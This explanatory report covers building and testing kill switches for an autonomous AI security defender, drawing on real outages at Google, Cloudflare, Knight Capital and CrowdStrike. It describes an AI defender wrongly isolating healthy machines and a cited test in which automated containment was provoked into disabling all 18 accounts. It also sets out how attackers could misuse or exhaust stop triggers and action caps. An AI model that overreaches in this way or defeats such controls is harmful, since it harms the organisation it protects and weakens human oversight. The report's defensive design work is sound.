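A power failure at a Google data centre in Britain shows how an emergency control can fail for the same reason as the equipment it is meant to overrule. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the site's only active supply line. Staff had disconnected the second line for repairs. An automatic controller should have started the diesel generators, but its sensor was on the live side of the open breaker. The sensor detected voltage on the disconnected line, so the controller registered a healthy supply and didn't start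 the generators.

The servers had about five minutes of battery power. Staff tried to use the controller to switch the site to a standby supply, but the same false reading blocked their command. They then transferred the load themselves, but the standby supply did not restore power until about an hour after the fault. The site's reserve controller was no help because it ran identical logic and used the same sensors.

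A vendor trying to protect a defender from intruders could make its kill switch unreliable. For example, the console might block pauses during an active attack so that an intruder with a stolen login can't switch the defender off. But if the console relies on the defender to detect attacks, operators also couldn't pause a defender that mistakes healthy laptops for infected ones. The kill switch shouldn't depend on any judgement by the defender.

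### Forty minutes to press a button

Google's engineers had included a "red button" to turn off the new code that disrupted its cloud on 12 June 2025. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May, engineers had added new quota checks and released them region by region. The new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release, so the rollout never ran it.

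On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

| Time since the start | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are assessing the incident |
| 10 minutes | They know the cause and begin to prepare the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The button is ready to roll out |
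| 40 minutes | The rollout is complete, and regions are recovering |

The diagnosis took 10 minutes, but the button took another 30, and Google doesn't explain why. An AI defender wrongly isolating one healthy machine per second would have isolated 2,400 in those 40 minutes, 1,800 of them after the diagnosis.

Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, suspects that the engineers relied on the button instead of a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on gradually, one region or project at a time. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault during internal testing. Congdon is an outsider guessing at the engineers' reasoning, and concedes that the change may have been hard to put behind a flag. Still, the conclusion that kill switches are "necessary but not sufficient" seems right. The ability to stop a defender is a weak reason to give it wider permissions if stopping it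 takes 40 minutes.

Ordinary rollbacks can also be slow. Google Cloud reported that a configuration change on 27 February 2026 disrupted the safety filter that all Gemini models share. Engineers got an alert after 17 minutes. Reversing the change and adding capacity took another hour and 41 minutes.

In Cloudflare's December outage, the faulty setting and its later correction each reached the whole network in about a minute. Automated alerts came three minutes after the faulty change, but most of the remaining time passed before anyone reversed it. Cloudflare says its own security controls again kept staff from the tools they needed. When a vendor advertises a stop that works "in seconds", the figure may cover only the time after someone issues the command.

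### Repairs based on the wrong diagnosis

On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its order router, the program that sends share orders to exchanges, malfunctioned for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a software update in which a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers.

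The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated an older function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg ran without its counter and kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

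Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg was then running on every server in the router.

Rolling back a recent change is normally a sensible first response. An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly recommends "generic mitigations", emergency actions that work even if nobody fully understands the outage, and calls rollback probably the most common one. Knight's rollback failed because the old software was no longer safe with the new orders. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whatever the cause, though Knight would still have had to deal with the shares it had already bought and sold. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a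 malfunctioning system.

Knight's staff also had poor information. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and a Power Peg error. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight's main risk monitor relied on people to watch it, didn't display the limits they were supposed to enforce, and lagged on busy days. One group at Knight had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies, but the router had no equivalent.

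Operators can be tempted to try a risky remedy when they have a plausible but mistaken theory of what went wrong, like the Cloudflare team's early suspicion of an attack in November 2025. Google describes a YouTube outage in which engineers used a risky procedure to shed load from the servers and caused a cascading failure.

When an analyst sees healthy laptops going offline at 02:30, the cause could be a bad update, an attacker's hidden instructions or a misconfigured rule. Revoking the defender's credentials helps in all three cases. Restoring yesterday's version helps if the cause is a bad update, and perhaps if it is a misconfigured rule that somebody changed that day. It is better to stop the defender before looking for the cause, unless there are signs that it is holding back a real attack.

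### One missed copy, and damage already done

Knight's update covered seven of eight servers, and the one it missed was enough to start the disaster. Incomplete coverage can also undermine a stop, but the effect depends on where the stop acts. A single missed standby copy of the harness can keep isolating machines at full speed. If the company instead places a stop signal on each sensor and misses 40 of 5,000 laptops, the defender can isolate only those 40. Missing a few places does less harm when the stop acts at the targets, but staff have to reach many more of them.

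Even after a stop with full coverage, repairs can take far longer than the stop. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task that ran out of control in much the way a defender might. The task was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. It queried a database for the blocks awaiting deletion but left a value in the query empty, so the database returned every block and the task began to delete them all.

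An engineer shut the task down after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, and customers' services on those addresses were unreachable. Some customers could restore their own addresses through the dashboard. For about 300 blocks, a software bug had also removed the related settings from Cloudflare's servers, and engineers finished restoring everything at 23:03 UTC, more than four hours after the shutdown.

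The task withdrew the blocks gradually, at about 22 a minute, which gave the engineer time to save the other three quarters. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker to halt changes that are too fast or too broad. A breaker that tripped at 50 withdrawals would have stopped the task after little more than two minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that the faulty task was itself part of Cloudflare's programme to prevent outages.

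### Overload on restart

Google's red button ended the crashes in June 2025, and smaller regions began to recover. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The lease backlog at AWS in October 2025 was part of a longer recovery. EC2, the AWS server-rental service, had problems for about 12 hours after the AWS database returned, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*.

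Such an overload doesn't clear by itself. Suppose the company stops its defender by cutting off the vendor's cloud, then reconnects all 5,000 sensors at once. The vendor's server can complete 50 connections per second, and a sensor that gets no answer within 30 seconds gives up and sends a new request.

In the first 30 seconds, the server connects 1,500 sensors, at 50 per second. The other 3,500 time out and send new requests, which join the queue behind the expired ones. If the server takes requests in order, it needs 70 seconds to work through the expired requests, and by then the new ones have expired too. Every 30 seconds, 3,500 more requests arrive and the server clears only 1,500, so it stays busy but connects no more sensors.

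The usual remedy is randomised exponential backoff, which Service Control lacked. After each failure, a client waits longer before it tries again, for example one second, then two, then four, plus a random amount so that the clients don't all return together. Spreading out the first attempts also helps, as it does with leases. If 5,000 sensors spread theirs over ten minutes, about eight would arrive per second, well within the server's capacity.

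Releasing isolated laptops can cause the same rush, because they may all contact the login service and download updates at once. Google's staff handled this well after the power failure in Britain by holding services back while storage devices recovered, then readmitting traffic gradually. A sudden stop can also strain the systems that take over. When the British site went down, its work moved automatically to neighbouring sites and overloaded them.

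Hochstein notes that systems behave differently during recovery and that this behavior is generally very difficult to test. A company can at least work out beforehand how many machines its login service and its vendor can handle per minute.

### Instant stops and staged changes

A stop has to take effect everywhere at once, but changes that do so are a common cause of outages, including Google's in June 2025 and both of Cloudflare's later that year. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* gives conflicting advice in consecutive lessons, which are to "canary" all changes (try each one on a small part of the system first) and to have a "Big Red Button".

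Cloudflare already released its software in stages. A new version went first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the release system could reverse it automatically if something went wrong. Changes to settings skipped these steps. In its December 2025 plan, Cloudflare called near-instant changes useful in many cases but "rarely necessary", and promised to treat settings like software.

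By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it in steps, monitors the network's health and rolls it back if necessary. Snapstone can handle control flags like the one that triggered the December outage. Cloudflare says its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", but does not say whether emergency stops are among the exceptions.

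Staging has costs of its own. Hochstein wonders whether Google's plan to copy quota data gradually will one day cause an outage because regions hold different versions. Two of Cloudflare's safeguards would also need adjusting before a company copied them for a defender's kill switch:

- A release system that watches for failures may treat a stop as one. When the defender stops acting, its activity drops to zero, and an automatic rollback could turn it on again. The health check for a stop should expect that drop and look for damage elsewhere.
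- Cloudflare's software now keeps the last good configuration when it can't read a new one. For a stop signal, the last good configuration is "run", so a garbled order would leave the defender active.

### Should emergency stops skip the stages?

Whether to stage a stop depends on how fast the defender is doing harm and how likely the stop is to do harm itself. Suppose the company's stop is a setting on each sensor. Staff could send it to 1% of the machines, wait five minutes, send it to 10%, wait another five minutes, and then send it to all. If the defender isolates r healthy machines a minute, this delay allows roughly

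r × (0.99 × 5 + 0.90 × 5) = 9.45r

more isolations than an instant stop would. An instant stop, however, might contain a fault like Cloudflare's and disconnect all 5,000 machines, whereas the first stage would reveal the fault after only 50. If the probability of such a fault is q, staging saves 4,950q machines on average. It is worth the delay only if 4,950q is greater than 9.45r.

| Healthy machines isolated | Extra isolations during a staged stop | Staging is better if the chance of a disastrous fault exceeds |
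|---|---|---|
| 60 a minute | 567 | 11% |
| 5 a minute | 47 | 1% |
| 20 an hour | 3 | 0.06% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

The calculation treats an isolated machine and a disconnected one as equally bad, assumes that any fault appears within five minutes, and ignores the harm the defender keeps doing if the first stage fails and staff need another way to stop it. The differences are still large enough to be useful. If the defender is isolating a machine every second, staff should stop it at once unless they seriously doubt the switch. If a rate limit already holds it to 20 machines an hour, ten minutes of caution adds very little harm.

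The last row describes Cloudflare's situation in December. The test rules were doing no harm to customers, so making the change in stages would have had no downside. An exemption from staging should therefore depend on how urgent the change is, not on which tool the engineer uses. If staff use the emergency channel for routine changes because it is quick, they take on its risks unnecessarily.

Google's engineers advise matching the risk of a remedy to the severity of the outage, and accept that staff can make an informed decision to bypass standard procedures when everything is broken. Surfing Complexity's *You can't judge risk in hindsight* (2024) disputes the advice on matching risk to severity. That advice is hard to follow for an analyst at 02:30, who may not know how severe the incident is or how risky the remedy will prove. A threshold agreed beforehand, such as ten wrong isolations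 in five minutes, would be easier to apply.

The company could also avoid most of the conflict by installing and testing the kill switch software in stages, weeks before anyone needs it. In an emergency, only a change from "run" to "stop" would then have to spread instantly, and every machine would already have handled that change at least once. Google's book on secure and reliable systems warns that tools for rapid change can make the wrong change too quickly, and advises building them to work as fast as possible while policy governs their use.

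Turning the defender back on is rarely as urgent as turning it off. Staff can restart it on 50 machines and watch what it does before restarting it on the rest. This also prevents 5,000 sensors from reconnecting at once. If an attack is under way, staff may have to move faster and accept more risk.

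## What should keep running after the stop?

Unlike a machine tool, an AI defender has no obvious safe state, because stopping it leaves 5,000 machines running, connected and less protected. Whoever stops it has to decide which protections stay on, and what to do about the machines and accounts it has already blocked.

The main loss from stopping an AI defender is speed. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team, in which Defender isolated a compromised machine 128 seconds after the first serious alert. The software took 102 seconds to decide, 14 to start the response and 12 to complete the isolation. If an analyst had needed half an hour to do the same, the attacker would have had about 28 more minutes. This is a single success that Microsoft chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often such software saves that much time.

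### Four grades of stop

Machine builders don't treat every stop alike. The electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains for a robot arm:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the robot to an orderly halt and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings it to an orderly halt but leaves the power on.

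According to *Stop Category*, from the sensor maker wenglor's glossary, operators may use stop categories 0 and 1 when there is danger, but not category 2. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* adds that a machine's risk assessment determines which categories it needs.

A defender can't change anything without its credentials and connections, so they correspond to the robot's power. A company could build four grades of stop on this basis.

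| Grade | What it keeps | What it loses | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze new actions | Alerts, investigation and existing blocks | Any new response by the defender | 2 |
| Require human approval | The defender's proposals, and its actions once a person agrees | Speed, especially at night | 2 |
| Fall back to fixed rules | Blocking of known malware, and simple playbooks | Responses to attacks that no rule describes | 0 or 1 for the AI |
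| Shut down fully | Other products and the firewall's own rules | Everything the defender and its sensors did | 0 or 1 for everything |

A freeze is a pause, so it suits small mistakes. The defender keeps its credentials during a freeze, so unless a separate gateway enforces the freeze, it has the same weakness as a category 2 stop.

The approval grade fails when requests arrive faster than people can read them. If the defender proposes one isolation per second and the analyst needs a minute to review each, 590 requests are waiting after ten minutes, and a genuine one may be anywhere among them. At that rate, freezing the defender is better.

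Staff should also check what a setting does before they rely on its name. Microsoft Defender's "Semi" automation level sounds as if it requires human approval, but Microsoft states that automatic attack disruption still acts without approval at that level. Only the "no automated response" level excludes a group of devices from it. CrowdStrike's controls are closer to the grades in the table. In November, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that teams can set each agent's autonomy, require approval for sensitive tools, and pause or stop an agent mid-task. These controls are part of the platform that runs the agents, so they can fail along with it.

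When the model has a serious fault, falling back to fixed rules is probably the best default. The rules work only if they run without the model and use their own credentials, since otherwise revoking the AI defender's access disables them too. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, suggests asking vendors whether customers can isolate the AI components without disrupting core security functions. If they can't, the only option is a full shutdown. A full shutdown is also right when the sensors are causing the damage or an attacker controls the whole product.

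For the last two grades, staff also have to choose between an immediate and an orderly stop. Suppose the defender replaces a firewall rule by deleting the old one and then adding the new one. An immediate stop between the two steps leaves the firewall with neither rule. For an orderly stop, the gateway could refuse new tasks at once, allow 30 seconds for unfinished ones, and then cut off the defender whether or not it has finished. The gateway has to time the 30 seconds itself, because a faulty harness might never report that it is done.

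### Open, closed or on old data

Other systems may depend on the defender's output. A firewall may get its list of blocked addresses from the defender, and a login page may use the defender's risk rating for each login. When the defender stops, each of these systems can fail open (let everything through), fail closed (block everything) or keep using the last good data.

In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had reviewed these choices across the products that handle customers' traffic. It prefers that a product fall back to its last known good configuration, which it calls "fail stale". If none is available, the product fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than no service. The bot-detection model from the November 2025 outage would now fail open if it had no old file, because letting some bots into a website is better than blocking every visitor.

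| System | First choice | If no usable old data exist |
|---|---|---|
| Office firewall | Keep the last good rules | Block incoming connections, but keep a route for administrators |
| Login check | Refuse any login it can't verify | Refuse, except for emergency accounts that another system checks |
| Endpoint agent | Keep the last working detection rules | Let the machine start without them and alert staff |

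Old data works well for a firewall, because most of its rules change slowly, but much less well for a login check, because a week-old list of valid accounts would admit an employee who left yesterday. A missing risk score is less serious than a failed password check, and the login page can ask everyone for a second factor when the score is missing. If an endpoint agent fails closed, it could lock 5,000 people out of their computers, which is more harm than most attacks would do in a morning. A company might still choose to fail closed on the few machines that hold its most sensitive data.

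Software must also distinguish a missing answer from an unfavorable one. Cloudflare's older proxy failed to do this in the November outage and gave every visitor a bot score of zero.

The last configuration that the software can read may be a bad one. If the defender has spent ten minutes adding healthy machines to a block list, the software can still read that list. Staff need dated copies so that they can restore the one from before the trouble began. They also need a record of what the defender did, so that they can add back any correct blocks made since then.

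### Records and expiry dates

In May 2020, Mike Dickin described a small version of this problem in a comment on Goldshtein's *Automate Windows Defender ATP response action* (2019), a Microsoft guide to automatic isolation. About 100 false alerts had caused an automated workflow to isolate about 80 machines. Staff released them one at a time during the night, but the releases seemed to time out for machines that were offline. Dickin asked whether a program could list the machines still isolated.

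A company can answer that question during an outage only if it keeps its own record. For each action, the record needs:

- the target, the time and the exact change;
- the state of the target beforehand;
- the evidence for the action;
- the command that reverses it;
- the time when it expires.

It is easy to overlook what state an account was in before the defender acted on it. If the defender "disables" 30 accounts, including two that belonged to former employees and were already disabled, a script that re-enables all 30 restores those former employees' access.

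The company's gateway should write the record to a server where the defender can't edit it. Isolation orders bypass the gateway, so a script has to copy them from the vendor's action history. If the script runs every minute and the defender isolates one machine per second, the copy will be missing at most about 60 machines if the vendor's service fails.

When blocks expire on their own, less work depends on the record. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that Microsoft's automatic isolation lifts after a set period unless an operator releases the machine earlier. Defender also releases automatically contained users within five days, which is a long time for someone contained by mistake. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes an automation that lets the administrator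 set how long isolation lasts.

Expiry can also depend on an event. Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* (2026) reports on a new Defender function that restricts unpatched systems until they are patched. If a defender has to be running to lift its own restrictions, they may remain after an emergency stop. Buyers should therefore ask whether the timer runs on the isolated machine, where it works without the vendor, or in the vendor's cloud, where it may stop when the defender does.

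Expiry releases infected machines along with healthy ones, so a short limit is reasonable only if somebody will look at the serious cases before it runs out.

### Undoing actions in a safe order

It is tempting to reverse everything at once, but some of the defender's actions were probably correct. A sensible order might be:

1. Cancel pending orders, so that the defender's old decisions don't undo the repairs.
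2. Restore the accounts and machines that staff need for the repair itself.
3. Restore shared systems such as login servers and the hosts that run virtual machines.
4. Release machines with no sign of an attack, in batches that the login service can handle.
5. Examine the suspicious machines and accounts, and release them last.

Shared systems are among the first to release because each one can free many others. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that isolating a server running Hyper-V, the company's virtual machine software, cuts off every virtual machine on it. Containing a user on a domain controller, one of the servers that check logins on a Windows network, changes a policy that spreads to the other controllers. Undoing the containment changes the policy again and starts another round of synchronisation.

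Undoing a user containment also requires Microsoft's most powerful administrator role. Microsoft advises companies to reserve that role for emergencies, so the analyst on duty at 02:30 may well not have it.

When two actions affect the same object, staff should reverse the later one first. If the defender narrowed a firewall rule at 02:14 and deleted it at 02:20, staff have to restore the narrow rule before they can widen it. With a complete copy of the earlier settings, they can skip the intermediate step. Some actions, such as deleting a file, can't be reversed from a log entry, which is a good reason to let the defender quarantine files but not delete them.

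In a real attack, the device and the user should be isolated together and released together. Microsoft argues that isolating only one of them leaves gaps. Releasing only one does too, because if staff clean a laptop and reconnect it while the attacker still knows the owner's password, the attacker can return.

### 400 isolated machines and no console

Suppose the company's defender correctly isolates the accounts laptop at 02:12 because ransomware is encrypting its files. At about 02:23, a fault makes the defender start isolating one healthy machine per second. The analyst presses the kill switch at 02:30, and it works. By then the defender has isolated 400 machines: 280 laptops in the office, 100 in people's homes and 20 servers. The vendor's console also fails at 02:30 and stays down for six hours, about as long as SentinelOne's did in May 2025.

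If isolation works as it does in Microsoft's product, the machines can reach only the vendor's service, and every ordinary way of releasing them depends on that service:

- The release button is in the console.
- A program can request releases instead, but Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API* shows that each request covers one machine and goes to Microsoft's cloud.
- For Windows machines that don't respond, Microsoft offers a script that forces the release. Staff download it from the same console, it works on one machine only, and it expires after three days. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* explains that someone then has to copy it to the machine and run it there as an administrator.

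The kill switch has stopped the defender, but 400 isolated machines stay offline. Linux servers are an exception because, according to Microsoft, an administrator can end a server's isolation by changing its packet-filter rules. The administrator would have to do this from the server's own keyboard or through a management port.

When the console returns at 08:30, the engineer has to make sure the vendor has cancelled the queued isolation orders before lifting any block on the vendor's cloud at the office firewall. Releasing 400 machines takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds with a prepared program that sends one release per second, but 6 hours and 40 minutes if an analyst clicks through them at one per minute.

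| Preparation | Most machines are back by |
|---|---|
| Isolation expires after four hours, on a timer in each sensor | 06:30 |
| A program that sends the releases | 08:37 |
| None, with one analyst at the console | 15:10 |

Some machines will miss the release. Microsoft warns that isolated machines behind a web proxy may not recover, and that those sending all their traffic through a company VPN (an encrypted link to the office) can't reach its service. If 40 of the home laptops use such a VPN, a technician has to help each owner get the script onto a computer with no network and run it with administrator rights. At 15 minutes each, that is ten hours of work. Microsoft recommends letting Defender's traffic bypass the VPN, which would avoid most of this work.

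The four-hour timer produces the best result here, but it also reconnects the infected accounts laptop to the network at 06:12. Nobody can extend the isolation while the console is down, so somebody has to unplug the laptop or disable its network port before then. The company's own record shows which of the 400 machines it is, because the laptop's entry lists file encryption as the evidence and comes 11 minutes before the others.

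Microsoft also offers selective isolation, which lets customers choose which services keep working on an isolated machine. Staff could keep using those services during the outage. Each exception is also a route for an attacker, so the list should be short.

### Why withdrawing a bad file was not enough

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 followed the same pattern on a far larger scale. The company quickly withdrew the cause, but the effects remained. CrowdStrike's sensor ran partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. The sensor frequently received files of detection rules, which contained patterns of suspicious behaviour and were separate from its AI models.

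CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between one type of rule, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because every earlier rule accepted anything in the 21st field. On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value there. The program that checked the file passed it because the program was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. Sensors then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

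CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* dates the faulty file to 04:09 UTC and the restored version to 05:27, 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected machines that came online after that, but many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Staff had to start those machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, about 99% of the usual number of sensors were online again.

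The sensor crashed the whole computer, so it failed neither open nor closed. If it had rejected the new file and kept the old one, the machines would have continued working with slightly outdated protection.

CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of values, both when it builds the sensor and while the sensor runs. It now sends new rules to successive groups of machines, with time to watch for trouble and a way to roll back, and customers can choose when and where they receive them. Microsoft's list of its own changes includes gradual updates and Quick Machine Recovery, which can remotely repair machines that fail to start. Quick Machine Recovery deals most directly with the problem of July 2024, because a machine can receive the fix without a working copy of Windows.

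Microsoft has also worked on moving security products out of the kernel. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview for selected vendors. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026) reports that the finished platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026 and lists CrowdStrike among the partners. Security products can now run as ordinary programs while Windows handles the sensitive operations for them. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* reports that Windows can also recover if a security product or one of its rules causes problems at startup.

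Vendors won't all move out of the kernel at once, and it has advantages that they are reluctant to lose. Before the release, the Windows specialist Pavel Yosifovich told Channel Dive that a kernel driver can end a malicious program before it does anything, whereas an ordinary program may be notified too late. The new platform lets products request a block in some cases, which may partly answer that objection. Jeff Tang, another specialist, warned that malware would have the same privileges as the product trying to stop it. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET expected some software to stay in the kernel. The change would have prevented the crashes of 2024, but a product outside the kernel can still apply a wrong rule, so a defender could still isolate 400 healthy machines.

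### Restarting the defender

Once the 400 machines are back, the company will want its defender back too, especially if the ransomware on the accounts laptop came from an intruder who is still active. Before anyone restores its power to act, these conditions should hold:

- Staff have found and removed the cause, or have gone back to a model and settings from before the fault.
- Somebody has checked that the model and its data are intact and behave as expected, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends before organisations re-enable autonomous functions.
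- The defender has new credentials, and its queues hold no old orders.
- Staff have confirmed or reversed every action in the record, or assigned it to somebody.
- The kill switch is ready for use again.

Staff can then restore the defender through the grades in reverse order. At first it only proposes actions, and staff compare them with their own judgement. Microsoft similarly tries new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely. Next, the defender acts with approval, and finally without it, on perhaps 50 machines. The Australian guide would limit actions taken without approval at the time to those that are narrow, reversible and approved in advance.

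How long the trial should last depends on the error rate the company can accept. If each proposed action is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n correct proposals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 30 correct proposals, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%. It takes about 300 correct proposals in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, and a company with five genuine isolations a week would need more than a year to reach 300.

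It can get there sooner by replaying old alerts to the defender with its tools disconnected. The replay should include alerts from the night of the fault, because 300 ordinary ones may not contain whatever triggered it. If staff can't reproduce the fault and never find its cause, a clean replay is weak evidence. It is then safer to keep the defender on human approval and let fixed rules cover the hours when one analyst is on duty.

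## Who should be able to press the switch, and when?

An intruder who plans to encrypt a company's files has a strong reason to disable its security software first. Vendors therefore make that software hard to switch off, which also hinders an owner who needs to switch it off in an emergency. An intruder can also use a kill switch that is easy to press, but making it harder to press may slow the analyst on duty too much.

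### Tamper protection and offline codes

Tamper protection blocks attempts to change a security product's settings, stop it or remove it. Microsoft's version has a troubleshooting mode that lets an authorised administrator change settings that are normally locked. The administrator turns it on for a device from the Defender portal. The mode can take up to 15 minutes to become active and switches off automatically after four hours. A device can spend at most eight hours a day in this mode, and a local administrator still can't turn off the antivirus while it is active.

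These limits suit an engineer checking whether the antivirus wrongly blocks a program, but they make the mode a poor emergency stop. A defender that isolates one healthy machine per second would isolate 900 in those 15 minutes. The mode also depends on the vendor's portal. It affects only the antivirus on the device, so a cloud service could keep choosing targets.

Turning off Microsoft's automatic attack disruption altogether is slower still. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, a customer must open a support case and briefly explain the decision. Administrators can exclude groups of devices themselves, but those devices also lose automated investigation.

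Some vendors provide codes that work without a network. CrowdStrike's *How to use Uninstall Protection for the Falcon Agent* describes a single-use code that lets a technician remove the sensor from one device, even if it is offline. Staff with a special role look up the code in CrowdStrike's console or request it through a program, so they need to collect it before an outage. Inventive HQ's guide to the same product describes a bulk code that covers every machine under one policy and doesn't expire, but a machine has to connect to CrowdStrike's cloud to receive it.

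Neither kind of code would quickly stop a defender across 5,000 machines. At five minutes per machine, a technician with single-use codes would need about 417 hours. The bulk code is faster, but if the company kept it active all the time, a thief who copied it could remove the sensor from every machine. A reasonable compromise is to check with the vendor how long single-use codes stay valid, then keep codes in the safe for the 20 or so most important servers.

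An authorised stop can also look like an attack. Microsoft lists attempts to stop its sensor among the events that raise an alert. An AI defender that receives such an alert and still has its credentials might isolate the machine the analyst is working from. It is therefore safer to revoke the defender's credentials first and stop the sensors last.

### One person or two

On 11 March 2026, attackers struck Stryker, an American medical technology company. A week later CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned organisations about attacks that misuse endpoint management software, which administrators use to configure or wipe many machines at once. If the company in the example used such software to send a stop signal to all its sensors, an intruder who controlled the software could send the same signal.

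CISA recommended that organisations give each role only the permissions it needs, require logins that resist phishing, and have a second administrator approve high-impact changes, including scripts and device wipes. A common phishing-resistant login uses a hardware key, a small device that the analyst plugs in or taps. This adds a few seconds if the analyst carries the key and a few minutes if it is in a safe.

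A second approver can add far more. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains how this works in Intune, its device-management service:

1. An administrator submits the change with a written justification.
2. A different administrator approves it. Nobody can approve their own request, whatever their role.
3. The first administrator returns to the request and selects "Complete", and only then does Intune make the change.

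Intune doesn't notify anyone at any stage, so the requester has to phone the approver and then keep checking the page. If the company follows CISA's advice and delivers its stop signal by script, the lone night-shift analyst has to wake a colleague to stop the defender that way.

| Safeguard | Misuse it makes harder | Added delay | Healthy machines isolated meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key that the analyst carries | Login with a stolen password | 10 seconds | 10 |
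| Hardware key in a safe | The same, and theft of the key | 3 minutes | 180 |
| Second approver in the room | Misuse by one insider or one stolen account | 2 minutes | 120 |
| Second approver asleep at home | The same | 20 minutes | 1,200 |
| Alert whenever someone uses the switch | None directly, but colleagues can reverse a false stop | None | 0 |

The delays are illustrative, and the last column assumes one isolation per second. Two-person approval also makes a failed stop more likely. If the switch fails 1% of the time and each of two analysts fails to act 10% of the time (HSE's figure), the stop fails about 2% of the time when either analyst can press the switch and about 20% of the time when both must act.

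The company can set different rules for different grades of stop. The analyst on duty could freeze the defender or fall back to fixed rules alone, because an intruder who misused that power would still face the fixed rules or the blocks already in place. A full shutdown or a restart would need two people. If the second person doesn't answer within five minutes, the analyst could go ahead alone. An intruder with the analyst's login could also wait out those five minutes, so each request should alert several people on their phones by a route that doesn't depend on the defender or the company login.

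The company needs one named person on every shift who can press the company's own switch, even if the vendor or a government can also order a stop.

### Automatic triggers and action limits

A fast automated defence can do a lot of damage before anyone reaches the switch. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, argue that people must control such systems by setting limits beforehand instead of approving actions in the moment. In their electricity grid example, the defence may isolate part of a network within milliseconds, but it may not alter the logic of safety-critical relays without a person's authorisation. They also want explicit thresholds at which a person has to intervene.

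An automatic trigger reacts in seconds at any hour, but an attacker can set it off. If it shuts the defender down after 50 isolations in ten minutes, anyone who can provoke 50 false alarms in that time can disable the defender. A safer trigger restricts the defender to fixed rules or to actions a human approves, and pages the analyst, who can then decide on a full shutdown.

People are better than automatic counters at catching rare but serious mistakes. The SANS Institute publishes a planning table by Lenny Zeltser in which a security team sets the AI's autonomy separately for each kind of action, such as reading, writing or deleting. Each grant of autonomy has an expiry date, and the team writes down in advance what would make it withdraw the grant, such as the agent removing two legitimate emails in a quarter. A counter that covers only ten minutes would not detect that pattern, so a person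 has to keep a tally.

Limits on the number of actions work best with a list of systems that the defender may not touch. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) examines how an attacker could provoke automated containment into locking a company out of its own systems. CSO Online reports that Enriquez built a test network with 18 user accounts and simulated an intruder in several of them. Microsoft's Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could then use the domain.

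A cap of five suspensions an hour would have spared 13 of those accounts for the first hour, but perhaps not the administrator's. If Defender had picked accounts at random, the administrator's would have had a 28% chance (5 ÷ 18) of being among the first five, and an attacker would try to get it suspended first. A list of protected accounts would have kept it working whatever the order. The test was small and was designed to provoke the failure. Johannes Ullrich, SANS's dean of research, told CSO Online that attackers can exploit such features when organisations leave them unconfigured. Microsoft did not comment on the paper, but pointed to the exemptions that customers can set.

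An attacker can use up a cap on isolations before the real attack begins. For example, triggering 20 false alarms on unimportant laptops would exhaust a cap of 20 isolations an hour. Reaching the cap should therefore alert the analyst, who needs a quick way to raise it.

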